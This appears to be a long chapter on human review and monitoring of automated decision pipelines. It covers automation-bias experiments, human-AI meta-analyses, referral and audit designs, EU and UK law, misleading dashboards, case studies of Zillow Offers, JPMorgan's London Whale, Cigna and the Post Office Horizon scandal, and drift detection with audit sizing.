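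Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. A clerk may approve a wrong match because the software recommends it, or overlook a duplicate invoice because the software didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence that people made both kinds of mistake with older automated systems, and evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis.

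*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomized experiment with eight versions of a task similar to checking invoices. The 2,784 participants extracted greenhouse gas emissions figures from ten tables in company reports, where experts had already established the correct figures. People were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had favorable attitudes to AI. An approval screen that accepts an invoice with one click but requires a form to reject it creates the same problem. Making both choices equally easy is an inexpensive improvement.

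Estimates of how often people follow wrong advice from AI (automation bias) vary. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found this bias in about 7% of cases, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger, though both findings are uncertain because there were few biased cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. It found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

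*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments that found much larger effects. In one, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In another, recruiters with a better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A firm therefore can't assume that its reviewers will be just as careful when the model improves.

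Some laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks where they had no stake or expertise. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. But a clerk clearing hundreds of invoices a day also has an incentive to work fast, so expertise alone may not protect the manufacturer.

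Human reviewers who reject correct answers do the most harm when the model is usually right. Suppose reviewers fix 60% of the model's errors but wrongly change 3% of its correct answers. On 1,000 cases where the model is right 97% of the time, they fix 18 of the 30 errors and create 29 new ones, so the total rises from 30 to 41. On 1,000 cases where it is right 70% of the time, they fix 180 errors and create 21, so the total falls from 300 to 141. At these rates, checking reduces errors only if the model is right less than about 95% of the time.

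The break-even point rises if the model's errors cost more than the reviewers'. With the invoice costs used earlier, $400 for posting a wrong invoice and $40 for refusing a good one, the same reviewers reduce total losses as long as the model is right less than 99.5% of the time. Paying the reviewers $6 a review lowers that limit to about 97%.

### Showing reviewers the probability

A calibrated probability could help a reviewer know when to trust the model. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with online workers. In the first, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve loans, then saw the model's estimate of repayment and could revise their answers. Each participant saw 20 cases, with probabilities from one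 of five versions of the model.

Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But it didn't noticeably change how much people trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its probabilities. With only 30 or 35 people per version, the experiments could have missed small effects.

Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the calibrated probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. People tend to treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If they react to a stated 90% as if it were 80%, the screen can show 90% when the true figure is 80%. With this adjustment, people's decisions followed the model significantly more closely than with calibration alone. The researchers measured agreement with the model, so the result doesn't show that the decisions were better. A firm using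 this method would have to keep the displayed number separate from the one its software compares with the threshold, because the displayed number is deliberately wrong.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI against people alone and against AI alone. It measured the differences using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

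| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI alone was better than the person alone, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and people with the AI's help were 69% accurate. In the same setup with pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

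Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), uses AI agents to find and combine new experiments on generative AI. Its 1,955 results from 420 papers show a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The agents may have made mistakes in selecting papers and extracting numbers, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. The update also excludes simple predictive models and classifiers, so the 2024 analysis applies more closely to most invoice pipelines.

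These averages are a strong argument against asking a person to approve every output of a more accurate model. They are weaker evidence against referral, where the software decides some cases and people decide others. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person instead made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI divided the work, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

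A firm can test whether its clerks or the model is more accurate on each kind of case by having the clerks judge test invoices without the model's help, then comparing both sets of answers with those of a more experienced colleague. If the clerks are more accurate on changed bank details but not on ordinary price comparisons, they should review the changed bank details.

### How a review becomes a signature

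For the table, suppose a pipeline makes 50,000 decisions a day, each review takes three minutes, and a reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews.

| Share referred | Cases a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 50 | 9 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 250 | 42 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 417 |

A firm with nine reviewers can handle a referral rate of 2%. If a new invoice layout raises the rate to 10%, the reviewers have only 39 seconds per case. They can let the queue grow by about 3,900 cases a day or approve cases without reading them properly. The log entry will be "approved by reviewer" either way, so managers may not notice the difference unless they record how long each review takes.

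Reviews can also weaken over the course of a day. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast meetings adjust more of the early forecasts and accept the later ones unchanged as they tire. This is only an anecdote, but a firm can easily check for the same pattern by comparing morning and afternoon rejection rates.

ProPublica's investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described very fast reviews at Cigna, a US health insurer. Cigna's PxDx software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved uses for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, three people could sign off on all 50,000 decisions in the example within a day.

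Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. It said that the process speeds up payment to doctors and doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. The speed of the denials makes it implausible that the doctors read each patient's records, though it doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since a simple rule can be right without a doctor's help.

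Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed. The ruling didn't establish that Cigna had broken the law, because at that stage a US court assesses whether the allegations would be unlawful if true.

Warnings lose their effect in a similar way. Citigroup's trader, for example, dismissed hundreds of them with one click. Adding approval steps can make this worse if each one leaves less time for the others.

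### Which errors each design can find

Six designs for human review find different errors, so most firms need more than one.

| Design | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | Any error visible in the documents, if reviewers have time | Errors that tired reviewers wave through |
| Referral by confidence | Errors where the model is unsure | Confident errors |
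| Referral by value | Expensive errors, however confident the model is | Small errors that add up |
| Random audit of confident cases | Common kinds of confident error, and how often they occur | Rare errors, and most individual errors |
| Planted test cases | Reviewers who approve without checking | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Judgment before the model's answer | Errors that reviewers would accept if they saw the answer first | Errors that people and the model both make |

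Having a person approve every case makes sense when a pipeline makes few decisions or when a single mistake could do serious harm. It also makes sense for the first weeks after launch, when the firm has little evidence about the model. At 50,000 decisions a day, approving every case requires hundreds of reviewers or very brief reviews.

Sending people only the cases where the model's confidence falls below a threshold uses reviewers' time well if the model's probabilities are good. The threshold follows from the costs of errors and reviews. But no one reviews a wrong answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.99, and hiring more people to review the referred cases doesn't change that. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which errors people can catch. Hill (2026) makes the related point in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* that thresholds and rules for exceptions can change who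 makes the decisions in practice.

Sending high-value decisions to a person catches some of those confident errors. As with the threshold tiers, "value" means how much the firm could lose. The 2025 spare-parts experiment supports this approach, because almost all the gain from human judgment came from the products with the highest margins.

A random audit is mainly a way to measure the error rate. If the pipeline refers 2% of its 50,000 daily decisions to a person and 0.5% of the other 49,000 are wrong, it makes 245 unreviewed errors a day. Auditing 200 of those 49,000 at random takes ten hours and finds about one error. After 20 working days, the firm has checked 4,000 cases and can estimate the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. A sudden rise to 5% would be obvious sooner, because the daily audit would find about ten errors instead of one. But if a fraud affects only 50 of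 the 49,000 cases, the day's audit has an 81% chance of missing all of them.

PayPal rechecked its stored labels for a sample of 500 coding sessions by having two AI judges label the sessions independently. The judges agreed on 376 sessions, but their answer matched the stored label in only 26.9% of those, according to Weng and colleagues. The stored labels had come from earlier AI judges, and the models, prompts and categories had changed since then. The two new judges could have shared some mistakes, but the mismatch was large enough to stop relying on the old labels.

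The manufacturer could test its clerks by adding invoices with known errors to the review queue and counting how many they reject. Airport security systems do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If the clerks catch 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so the firm should combine results from several months. The planted invoices have to look real, and the software must remove them before anyone pays them. They also give clerks more errors to find, which may help them stay alert when real errors are rare.

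In the last design, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the model's answer, so the answer can't influence that judgment. The reviewer may still abandon a correct judgment after seeing the model's answer. This design takes longer than confirming a suggestion, so it is best for expensive cases and for the random audit. If the firm mixes audit cases into the ordinary queue and hides the model's answers, clerks won't know which cases the model was confident about. Their answers can then serve as labels for the next calibration test.

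Adding AI checks costs a firm much less than adding human reviewers. Hill suggests that a firm used to sampling 10% of its transactions might now evaluate all of them, or assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. But the additional checks may repeat the same mistakes. Hill cites a study in which nine leading language models acting as judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

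For the pipeline with 50,000 decisions, the firm could sensibly start by referring uncertain and high-value cases, auditing 200 of the rest each day, and planting a few errors in the queue every week. If the audit keeps finding almost no errors in a group of invoices, the firm can refer fewer of them. If reviewers keep missing planted errors, the firm should reduce each reviewer's workload before referring more cases.

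### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This normally covers automatically refusing an individual a loan, but not matching a company's invoice or trading a share. A firm can still automate a decision covered by the article if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

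A decision still falls under Article 22 if a person gives it only token approval. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A person who approved loan refusals in a second or two would probably not meet that standard.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to probabilities in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for the probability that she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with the person.

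A firm that uses a decision model on individuals can't avoid Article 22 just by having the model produce a probability and an employee act on it. The ruling doesn't directly settle who is responsible when a lender sends its own question to a service such as Jev. The lender probably is, because it chooses the question and the purpose, whereas SCHUFA designed its own scores and sold them to many companies.

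The UK loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the general restriction with a narrower one for significant decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. Firms can make other significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a nominal check doesn't remove these duties.

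Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the act classifies as high-risk, including many used for hiring and judging individuals' creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

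## Questioning a confident dashboard

Someone also has to judge the pipeline as a whole, and that person usually works from a dashboard, a screen that reduces thousands of decisions to a few numbers. Suppose the manufacturer's finance director opens hers at the end of October and sees this:

| Measure | October |
|---|---|
| Invoices processed | 12,400 |
| Automation rate | 91% |
| Average confidence | 97% |
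| Average processing time | 1.8 seconds |
| Errors reported | 14 |

The 97% is the average probability that the model gave its own answers. Nobody has measured how many of those answers were right. The invoice count, automation rate and processing time measure how much work the pipeline did, and they would be the same if it had posted every invoice to the wrong supplier.

The director can spot a problem without more data. If the 97% is accurate, about 372 of the 12,400 answers were wrong, yet only 14 errors have been found. Clerks may have caught many of the others among the 9% of invoices they reviewed, or the model may be too cautious. If neither is true, most of the mistakes are still in the accounts.

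### How an estimate comes to look like a fact

Suppose the director asks for a proper check. Clerks audit 200 random invoices and find six errors, so the screen now shows "Accuracy: 97%". With so small a sample, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 93.6% to 98.9%, which means between roughly 140 and 800 mistakes in the month. If the screen leaves out that range, the director can't tell whether the figure comes from an audit of 200 invoices or 20,000.

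An average can also hide a group on which the model is much less accurate. Suppose 11,400 of the invoices are domestic and the model gets 98.5% of them right, while 1,000 are foreign and it gets only 70% right. Overall accuracy is 96.2%, close enough to the model's stated confidence to seem reassuring. But the foreign invoices, 8% of the total, account for 64% of the errors.

Delays in finding errors can make a pipeline appear to improve when nothing has changed. Suppose 3% of invoices are wrong every month, and the firm discovers 20% of them within one month, 60% within two and 90% within three. At the end of October, the dashboard will show an error rate of 2.7% for August, 1.8% for September and 0.6% for October. In November, the newest month will again look best. The firm can avoid this by giving each month's errors the same amount of time to be found, for example by counting only those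 it found within 30 days of posting each invoice.

A polished dashboard may also discourage questions. *The Hidden Risk in AI-Supported Decisions*, an opinion column by Zackrison, a professor of technology management, describes teams that pick apart rough outputs but argue less when the same material arrives as a clean dashboard with exact projections. His evidence is his own consulting work, though the experiments on automation bias make the claim plausible.

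Before giving the pipeline more work, the director should ask:

- How many of the invoices that the software posted by itself has a person checked, and did anyone choose them at random?
- What share of those were right, and how wide is the range around that figure?
- Which suppliers, countries or document types have the worst results, and how many cases does each result rest on?
- Which months are old enough for most of their errors to have surfaced?
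- Has anyone changed the model, the threshold or the definition of a measure since last month?
- Can someone outside the team recalculate the figure from the original records?
- What would this screen show if the model were wrong?
- Who answers for the result, and who can stop the pipeline?

If nobody can answer the first question, the accuracy is unknown, whatever the dashboard shows. The question about changes is most useful when the numbers have just improved, as JPMorgan's case shows, but it is also easy to skip then.

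### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, publishes automated price estimates for homes. In 2018 it began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, repaired the homes it bought and tried to resell them within a few months. To make money, it had to predict what a home would sell for after repairs, then subtract its costs and a margin to set its offer. From February 2021, Zillow used its website's estimate as the initial offer for some homes.

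On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the service. Zillow Group (2021) reports that the company reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. Fortune (2021) reports that Zillow owned 9,800 homes, had contracts to buy another 8,200 and expected to lose 5% to 7% across them all.

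A manager who watched only the volume of business at Zillow Offers would have seen rapid growth and missed the mounting losses. Third-quarter revenue was $1.17 billion, more than six times as much as a year earlier, when the pandemic had held back its purchases. Over the same period, the quarterly pre-tax loss of the Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers, rose from $76 million to $422 million.

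Zillow also couldn't know whether it had paid too much for a home until it resold it, so any profit shown on a dashboard before then would have been another estimate. Even the $304 million was an estimate, because it depended on the prices Zillow expected for the unsold homes.

A firm that buys homes can overpay even if its valuations are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose an algorithm values half of all homes 5% too high and the other half 5% too low, so its average error is zero. If 60% of owners accept an offer that is too high and 20% accept one that is too low, three-quarters of the homes the firm buys are ones it overvalued. It overpays by 2.5% on average, but a dashboard covering all homes would show no bias. To detect the problem, the firm has to measure the error on the homes it bought. Zillow's accounts don't separate losses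 of this kind from those caused by a change in the market.

Buying more homes doesn't cancel out a forecasting error that affects them all. If the forecast of next season's prices is 6% too high, it is too high for nearly every home, and the firm loses about the same percentage on 18,000 homes as on 18. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". That could explain an expected loss across the whole portfolio, but so could a model that was consistently too optimistic. One bad season is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

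### Was it the forecast or the business?

Zillow gave other reasons for closing the service. It wrote in a shareholder letter, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that the business would be consistently profitable only on a large scale, which would need too much capital and earn a much lower return than it had imagined. In another passage, quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow added that the service reached too few of its customers. The company had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", earning a fee-like margin on many sales without betting on prices.

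The accounts support this explanation. Without the $304 million write-down, the Homes segment would still have lost about $118 million in the third quarter, or 10% of its revenue. It had lost the same amount in the first half of the year, and $254 million in the first nine months of 2020. The business was losing money well before the write-down, although Zillow had always argued that it would profit only at scale.

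Repairs were a problem too. Fortune reports that two weeks before the closure, Zillow had paused its purchases and blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the homes. Zillow Group's own figures partly support this. Revenue in the Homes segment fell well short of the company's forecast, mainly because of backlogs in renovation and resale. A backlog also makes forecasting harder. If a home will wait two extra months for a new kitchen, the firm has to predict its price two months further ahead.

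The forecasting errors explain most of the third-quarter loss, but the low return on capital better explains why Zillow closed the service instead of repairing the model. The two are connected because a firm that owns thousands of homes must keep enough capital to survive a fall in all their prices. When prices are harder to predict, it needs more capital and earns less on each dollar of it.

Zillow's announcement doesn't cover how often staff rejected the algorithm's prices, or whether they had the authority to, so we can't conclude from the losses alone that more human checking would have prevented them. A local expert might have noticed that a particular house backed onto a railway line, but could easily have overestimated future market prices, as the algorithm did.

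### How JPMorgan's reported risk fell while its positions grew

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The trader behind the largest positions became known in the press as the London Whale. The bank tracked the office's risk using value at risk (VaR). If a portfolio's daily VaR is $100 million at the 95% level, the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 20.

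In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which gave a much lower figure. The portfolio then kept growing, and the net face value of its contracts roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

A risk committee had approved the new model, but the bank never built the software to run it automatically. Staff calculated the figure in spreadsheets. After the losses, the bank's Model Review Group found several errors in them. The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013), a blog post that quotes the bank's internal inquiry, singles out one formula. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to calculate

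relative change = (new rate − old rate) / ((new rate + old rate) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the two rates instead of their average, which halves the result. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct change is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have given 10/210, or 4.8%. Halving every change also halves the measured volatility, and a VaR calculated from that volatility is about half what it should be. A trader can then hold about twice the position under the same VaR limit.

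In April 2012 JPMorgan reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The formula error alone could account for a gap of about that size, but other differences between the two models may also have contributed.

Switching models could mislead the manufacturer's finance director in the same way, because a model that reports higher confidence raises the automation rate even if it is no more accurate.

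### Who noticed

People outside the office had better valuations of its positions. The SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013) lists the facts JPMorgan admitted when it settled with US and UK regulators. The firms on the other side of the trades valued some positions at $500 million less than the office's traders did, so they demanded large amounts of collateral. JPMorgan's investment bank also used more conservative prices for the same kind of derivatives. With those prices, the office would have reported about $750 million more in losses for the first quarter.

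The group that was supposed to check the traders' valuations was ineffective and too dependent on the traders. By late April, senior managers knew that the valuations differed from the investment bank's prices. They did not properly tell the board's audit committee before JPMorgan filed its first-quarter results, even though some executives had voiced reservations about signing the internal statements that supported those results. JPMorgan paid about $920 million in penalties across the four settlements.

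Trust in a computer was only part of the problem. The SEC accused traders of deliberately overvaluing the portfolio to hide losses, although it dropped its case against two of them in 2017. The lower VaR was also convenient because it brought the office back within its limit, and managers who want a particular answer have little reason to look for a mistake in the spreadsheet that produces it. The bank should have examined a model change that halved the reported risk more carefully than one that doubled it.

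### Horizon, where no model was guessing

People can defer to figures that involve no probability, as the UK Post Office did with its Horizon accounting software. Horizon recorded sales and cash in post office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the branch manager responsible. It made many managers repay the supposed shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds for theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls and had done so. Parliament overturned convictions as a group in 2024.

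A range beside the figure would not have helped, because the software wasn't estimating anything. The managers needed access to the system's error records and someone independent to examine them. Most had neither, so they had to disprove a number without seeing how the computer had produced it. A clerk blamed for a missing payment because of an ERP record could face the same problem, whether or not the pipeline contains an AI model.

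### What firms report about their own trust

In a 2026 survey by S&P Global's 451 Research, 17% of enterprises fully trusted the predictions of their own AI, down from a quarter in 2023 (Roy, 2026). Full trust in other companies' AI fell from 24% to 16%. Roy attributes much of the caution to models that can't explain their predictions, and expects that caution to keep people involved in decisions.

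Enterprises that have little trust in their AI's predictions don't necessarily check them closely. In the same survey, 36% of enterprises automated financial transactions from end to end with little or no routine human involvement, 33% did so for financial planning and analysis, and 31% for asset valuation. If the same respondents answered the question about trust, at least 19% of enterprises automate financial transactions without fully trusting their AI's predictions.

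That isn't necessarily careless, since a well-chosen threshold already allows for some errors. But the survey asked about general attitudes, while the people in these cases faced a specific number that an official process had already approved. A manager can doubt AI in general and still accept this month's 97%, especially if questioning it would delay the accounts.

Roy argues that financial decisions such as asset valuation suit automation because they depend on numbers rather than subjective judgment. That may be true of shares with a public price, but it poorly describes valuing a house that nobody has bought yet, or a derivative when two parts of the same bank disagree by $750 million about its value. Roy also gives a better test: automate decisions that are simple, low-risk, frequent and easy to reverse. Under that test, a company could automate posting small invoices but not buying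 houses.

### Adding ranges and past results

The simplest change is to put a range beside each figure. Suppose a home-buying firm expects to resell a house for $400,000, with an 80% chance that the price will be between $368,000 and $432,000. It pays $360,000 for the house and spends $30,000 on repairs and selling costs. The single estimate gives a profit of $10,000, while the range runs from a loss of $22,000 to a profit of $42,000. If the firm owns 18,000 such houses and they all sell for $368,000, it loses $396 million. A dashboard therefore needs a range for the whole portfolio as well as for each house, and the portfolio's range must allow for errors that affect many houses at once.

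Showing uncertainty may not be enough. In the experiments with rain forecasts and loans, better-calibrated probabilities barely changed how closely people followed the model. Those experiments tested single probabilities instead of ranges, so the evidence is indirect. A firm can depend less on how people read the screen by putting the range into the rule, for example by buying only if it can afford the loss at the low end.

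Showing past forecasts beside their outcomes is a more direct test. With a correct 95% VaR, losses should exceed the VaR on about one day in 20. If the VaR is half what it should be and returns are normally distributed, losses exceed it on about one day in five. Over 20 trading days, the bank would then expect about four such losses instead of one. With a correct VaR, four or more would occur in less than 2% of such periods, so the bank could have had strong evidence of a halved VaR within a month or two.

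But the test works only if the outcomes are accurate. If traders overvalue their positions, reported losses shrink and a bad VaR model appears to pass. The bank therefore needs prices from someone outside the trading desk. A reliability diagram similarly compares predicted probabilities with outcomes, and the finance director would learn far more from one than from the 97% average.

### Second opinions, owners and the right to halt

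JPMorgan's case is fairly good evidence that an independent second model can find an error and that finding it isn't enough. The investment bank's prices exposed the gap in valuations. Around the beginning of March 2012, another of JPMorgan's risk measures estimated the portfolio's extreme loss over a year at $6.3 billion. According to the US Senate's inquiry, a risk manager in the office dismissed the numbers as garbage. The eventual loss was close to that estimate partly by luck, since the measure doesn't predict the most likely loss. Still, JPMorgan should have investigated a warning of that size before the traders added to their positions.

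A second model helps most when it uses different data and a different method. The firm also has to decide in advance what happens when the models disagree. Otherwise, the people responsible for the first estimate get to choose which estimate to believe. The firm might hold every invoice for which the two models' probabilities differ by more than 20 percentage points, or freeze a portfolio when two valuations differ by more than a set amount.

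JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) describes how the bank responded to the losses with better control of its models and clearer reports to the board's risk committee, including reports on model approvals and breaches of significant limits. The committee would also have to approve the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer, which makes it harder for other executives to remove one who objects. The bank replaced the managers responsible, took back some of their pay and cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million.

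These measures address the failures that the inquiries found, but the January 2013 filing is too early to show whether they worked. It lists their effectiveness among the uncertainties facing investors, as companies commonly do. For a smaller firm, Zackrison recommends naming one person who owns the decision, setting a date to review it and agreeing on a sign that it has gone wrong. He offers no data on whether this improves decisions. Naming an owner could make matters worse if the firm rewards that person for a high automation rate, because every correction would count against their results.

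The right to halt a system doesn't help with commitments it has already made. When Zillow closed its home-buying service, it still had contracts to buy 8,200 homes. If nearly all of the expected fourth-quarter loss came from those purchases, the company would lose about $30,000 on each home. A firm whose decisions take months to complete therefore has to limit the commitments it makes before it sees the first results. For example, it could buy 200 homes in a new city and wait until most of them have sold before buying more.

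Whoever holds that right also has to receive a clear signal. Knight's 97 unread emails were correct warnings that nobody had a duty to act on. At JPMorgan, executives with reservations could hesitate to sign, but that alone didn't bring the problem to the audit committee. The manufacturer could let its internal auditor switch off automatic posting without the finance director's consent. Clerks would then have to approve the invoices until the auditor and the director agreed on what had gone wrong. At $6 a review, this would cost about $3,400 for each working day of October's volume.

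## Monitoring, recording and stopping the pipeline

An internal auditor who can switch off automatic posting needs to know when to do it. Wrong invoices can take months to surface, so the manufacturer also has to watch faster signs:

| Measure | Available | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of invoices with new layouts or missing fields | Same day | The invoices no longer resemble the test cases |
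| Spread of the probabilities | Same day | New kinds of invoice, or a new version of the model |
| Share of each answer, such as "wrong price" | Same day | The base rate has moved |
| Automation rate | Same day | Any of the above, or someone has changed the threshold |
| Overrides by clerks | Within days | The model has got worse, or clerks are reading more or less carefully |
| Accuracy in a random audit | Within weeks | The model makes more confident errors |
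| Accuracy once the outcomes are known | After months | The model has become less reliable |

Most of these measures are meant to detect drift, a change over time in the data, or in how it relates to outcomes, that makes a tested model less reliable. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank that refers a customer's message to a person whenever its model is less than 90% confident. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage it is four in ten. Each complaint is as easy to recognize as before, so the model's confidence may hardly change, but the number of messages it labels as complaints rises immediately. In a batch of 50 messages, the bank would get about 20 complaints instead of the usual five or so. At the normal complaint rate, chance alone would produce that many less than once in a million batches.

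Saeed and colleagues tried this kind of count on small open models and, with batches of 50 answers, caught 95% to 99% of the changes that other measures had missed. Those changes were large, so a firm would need bigger batches to detect small ones.

They also used a running total, which is better at catching slow changes. Suppose the manufacturer normally refers 9% of its invoices. Each day it subtracts 10 from that day's percentage and adds the result to the total, which it resets to zero if it turns negative. If the rate stays at 11%, no single day stands out, but the total rises by one point a day and reaches an alarm level of five within a working week.

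After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues apply a stricter threshold to every case, which limits the damage but does not guarantee an error rate. Their best method still exceeded the 10% error target in three to five of 27 tests on changed data.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A fund can score a one-day forecast the next day, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If its model underestimates how often self-employed people repay, the applicants the bank wrongly refuses leave no repayment records to reveal the error, so a new model trained on the bank's own loans won't correct it.

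The bank can find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it would normally refuse 2,000 applicants a month, but lends $500 each to 40 of them. If ten repay nothing, the bank loses $5,000, less the interest from the other 30. After a year it has 480 such loans and can estimate the default rate to within about four percentage points. Each loan represents 50 applicants the bank would normally refuse, so the bank must give it 50 times the weight of an ordinary loan when it combines the two groups. A default also hurts the borrower, which is a good reason to keep these loans small.

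A review is enough when a person can find out the truth without taking the risk. A clerk can call the supplier about a refused invoice, and a bank can ask a customer whether a declined card payment was genuine. A fund can look up the later price of shares it didn't buy, although that price doesn't reflect the effect its own order would have had.

The sample has to be random because the cases people already review are unusual. Suppose clerks check 900 referred invoices, on which the model is right 80% of the time, and 100 random automatic postings, on which it is right 98% of the time. Pooling them gives an accuracy of 81.8%. If the pipeline refers 9% of invoices and posts the other 91%, the model's accuracy across all invoices is 0.91 × 98% + 0.09 × 80%, or 96.4%.

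### How many cases to audit

Suppose 98% of the invoices the model posted with high confidence were right at launch, and the firm wants to detect a drop to 95%. For this group, a wrong posting costs $200 and a review costs $6. At 98%, errors cost the firm $4 per invoice on average, which is less than a review. At 95% they cost $10, so the firm should review these invoices before posting them.

The firm audits a fixed number at random and raises an alarm if it finds too many errors. The next table uses an alarm level that a model that is still 98% accurate would trigger about 5% of the time or less.

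| Invoices audited | Errors expected at 98% | Errors expected at 95% | Alarm at | False alarm | Chance of catching the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 5 errors | 5% | 56% |
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 8 errors | 5% | 79% |
| 300 | 6 | 15 | 11 errors | 4% | 89% |
| 500 | 10 | 25 | 16 errors | 5% | 98% |

Auditing 300 invoices takes 15 hours and costs $1,800. This is cheap compared with the fall in accuracy, which costs $60,000 a month if the pipeline posts 10,000 of these invoices a month. But the audit is slow, since a firm that checks 15 invoices each working day needs four weeks to reach 300.

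The firm also has to fix the sample size in advance. With one test a month, a false alarm rate of 4% means about one false alarm every two years. If a manager checks the tally every morning and acts the first time it looks bad, false alarms will be much more common. A group that could fail separately, such as foreign suppliers, needs its own sample of 300.

### When the vendor changes the model

A firm that rents its model can find that a different version is running. The early studies of Jev that named a version used 1.13, according to *Typed Decision Models*. By 27 October, about six weeks after the launch, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) was testing version 1.14. A firm that set a threshold in September might by then have been applying it to a version it had never tested.

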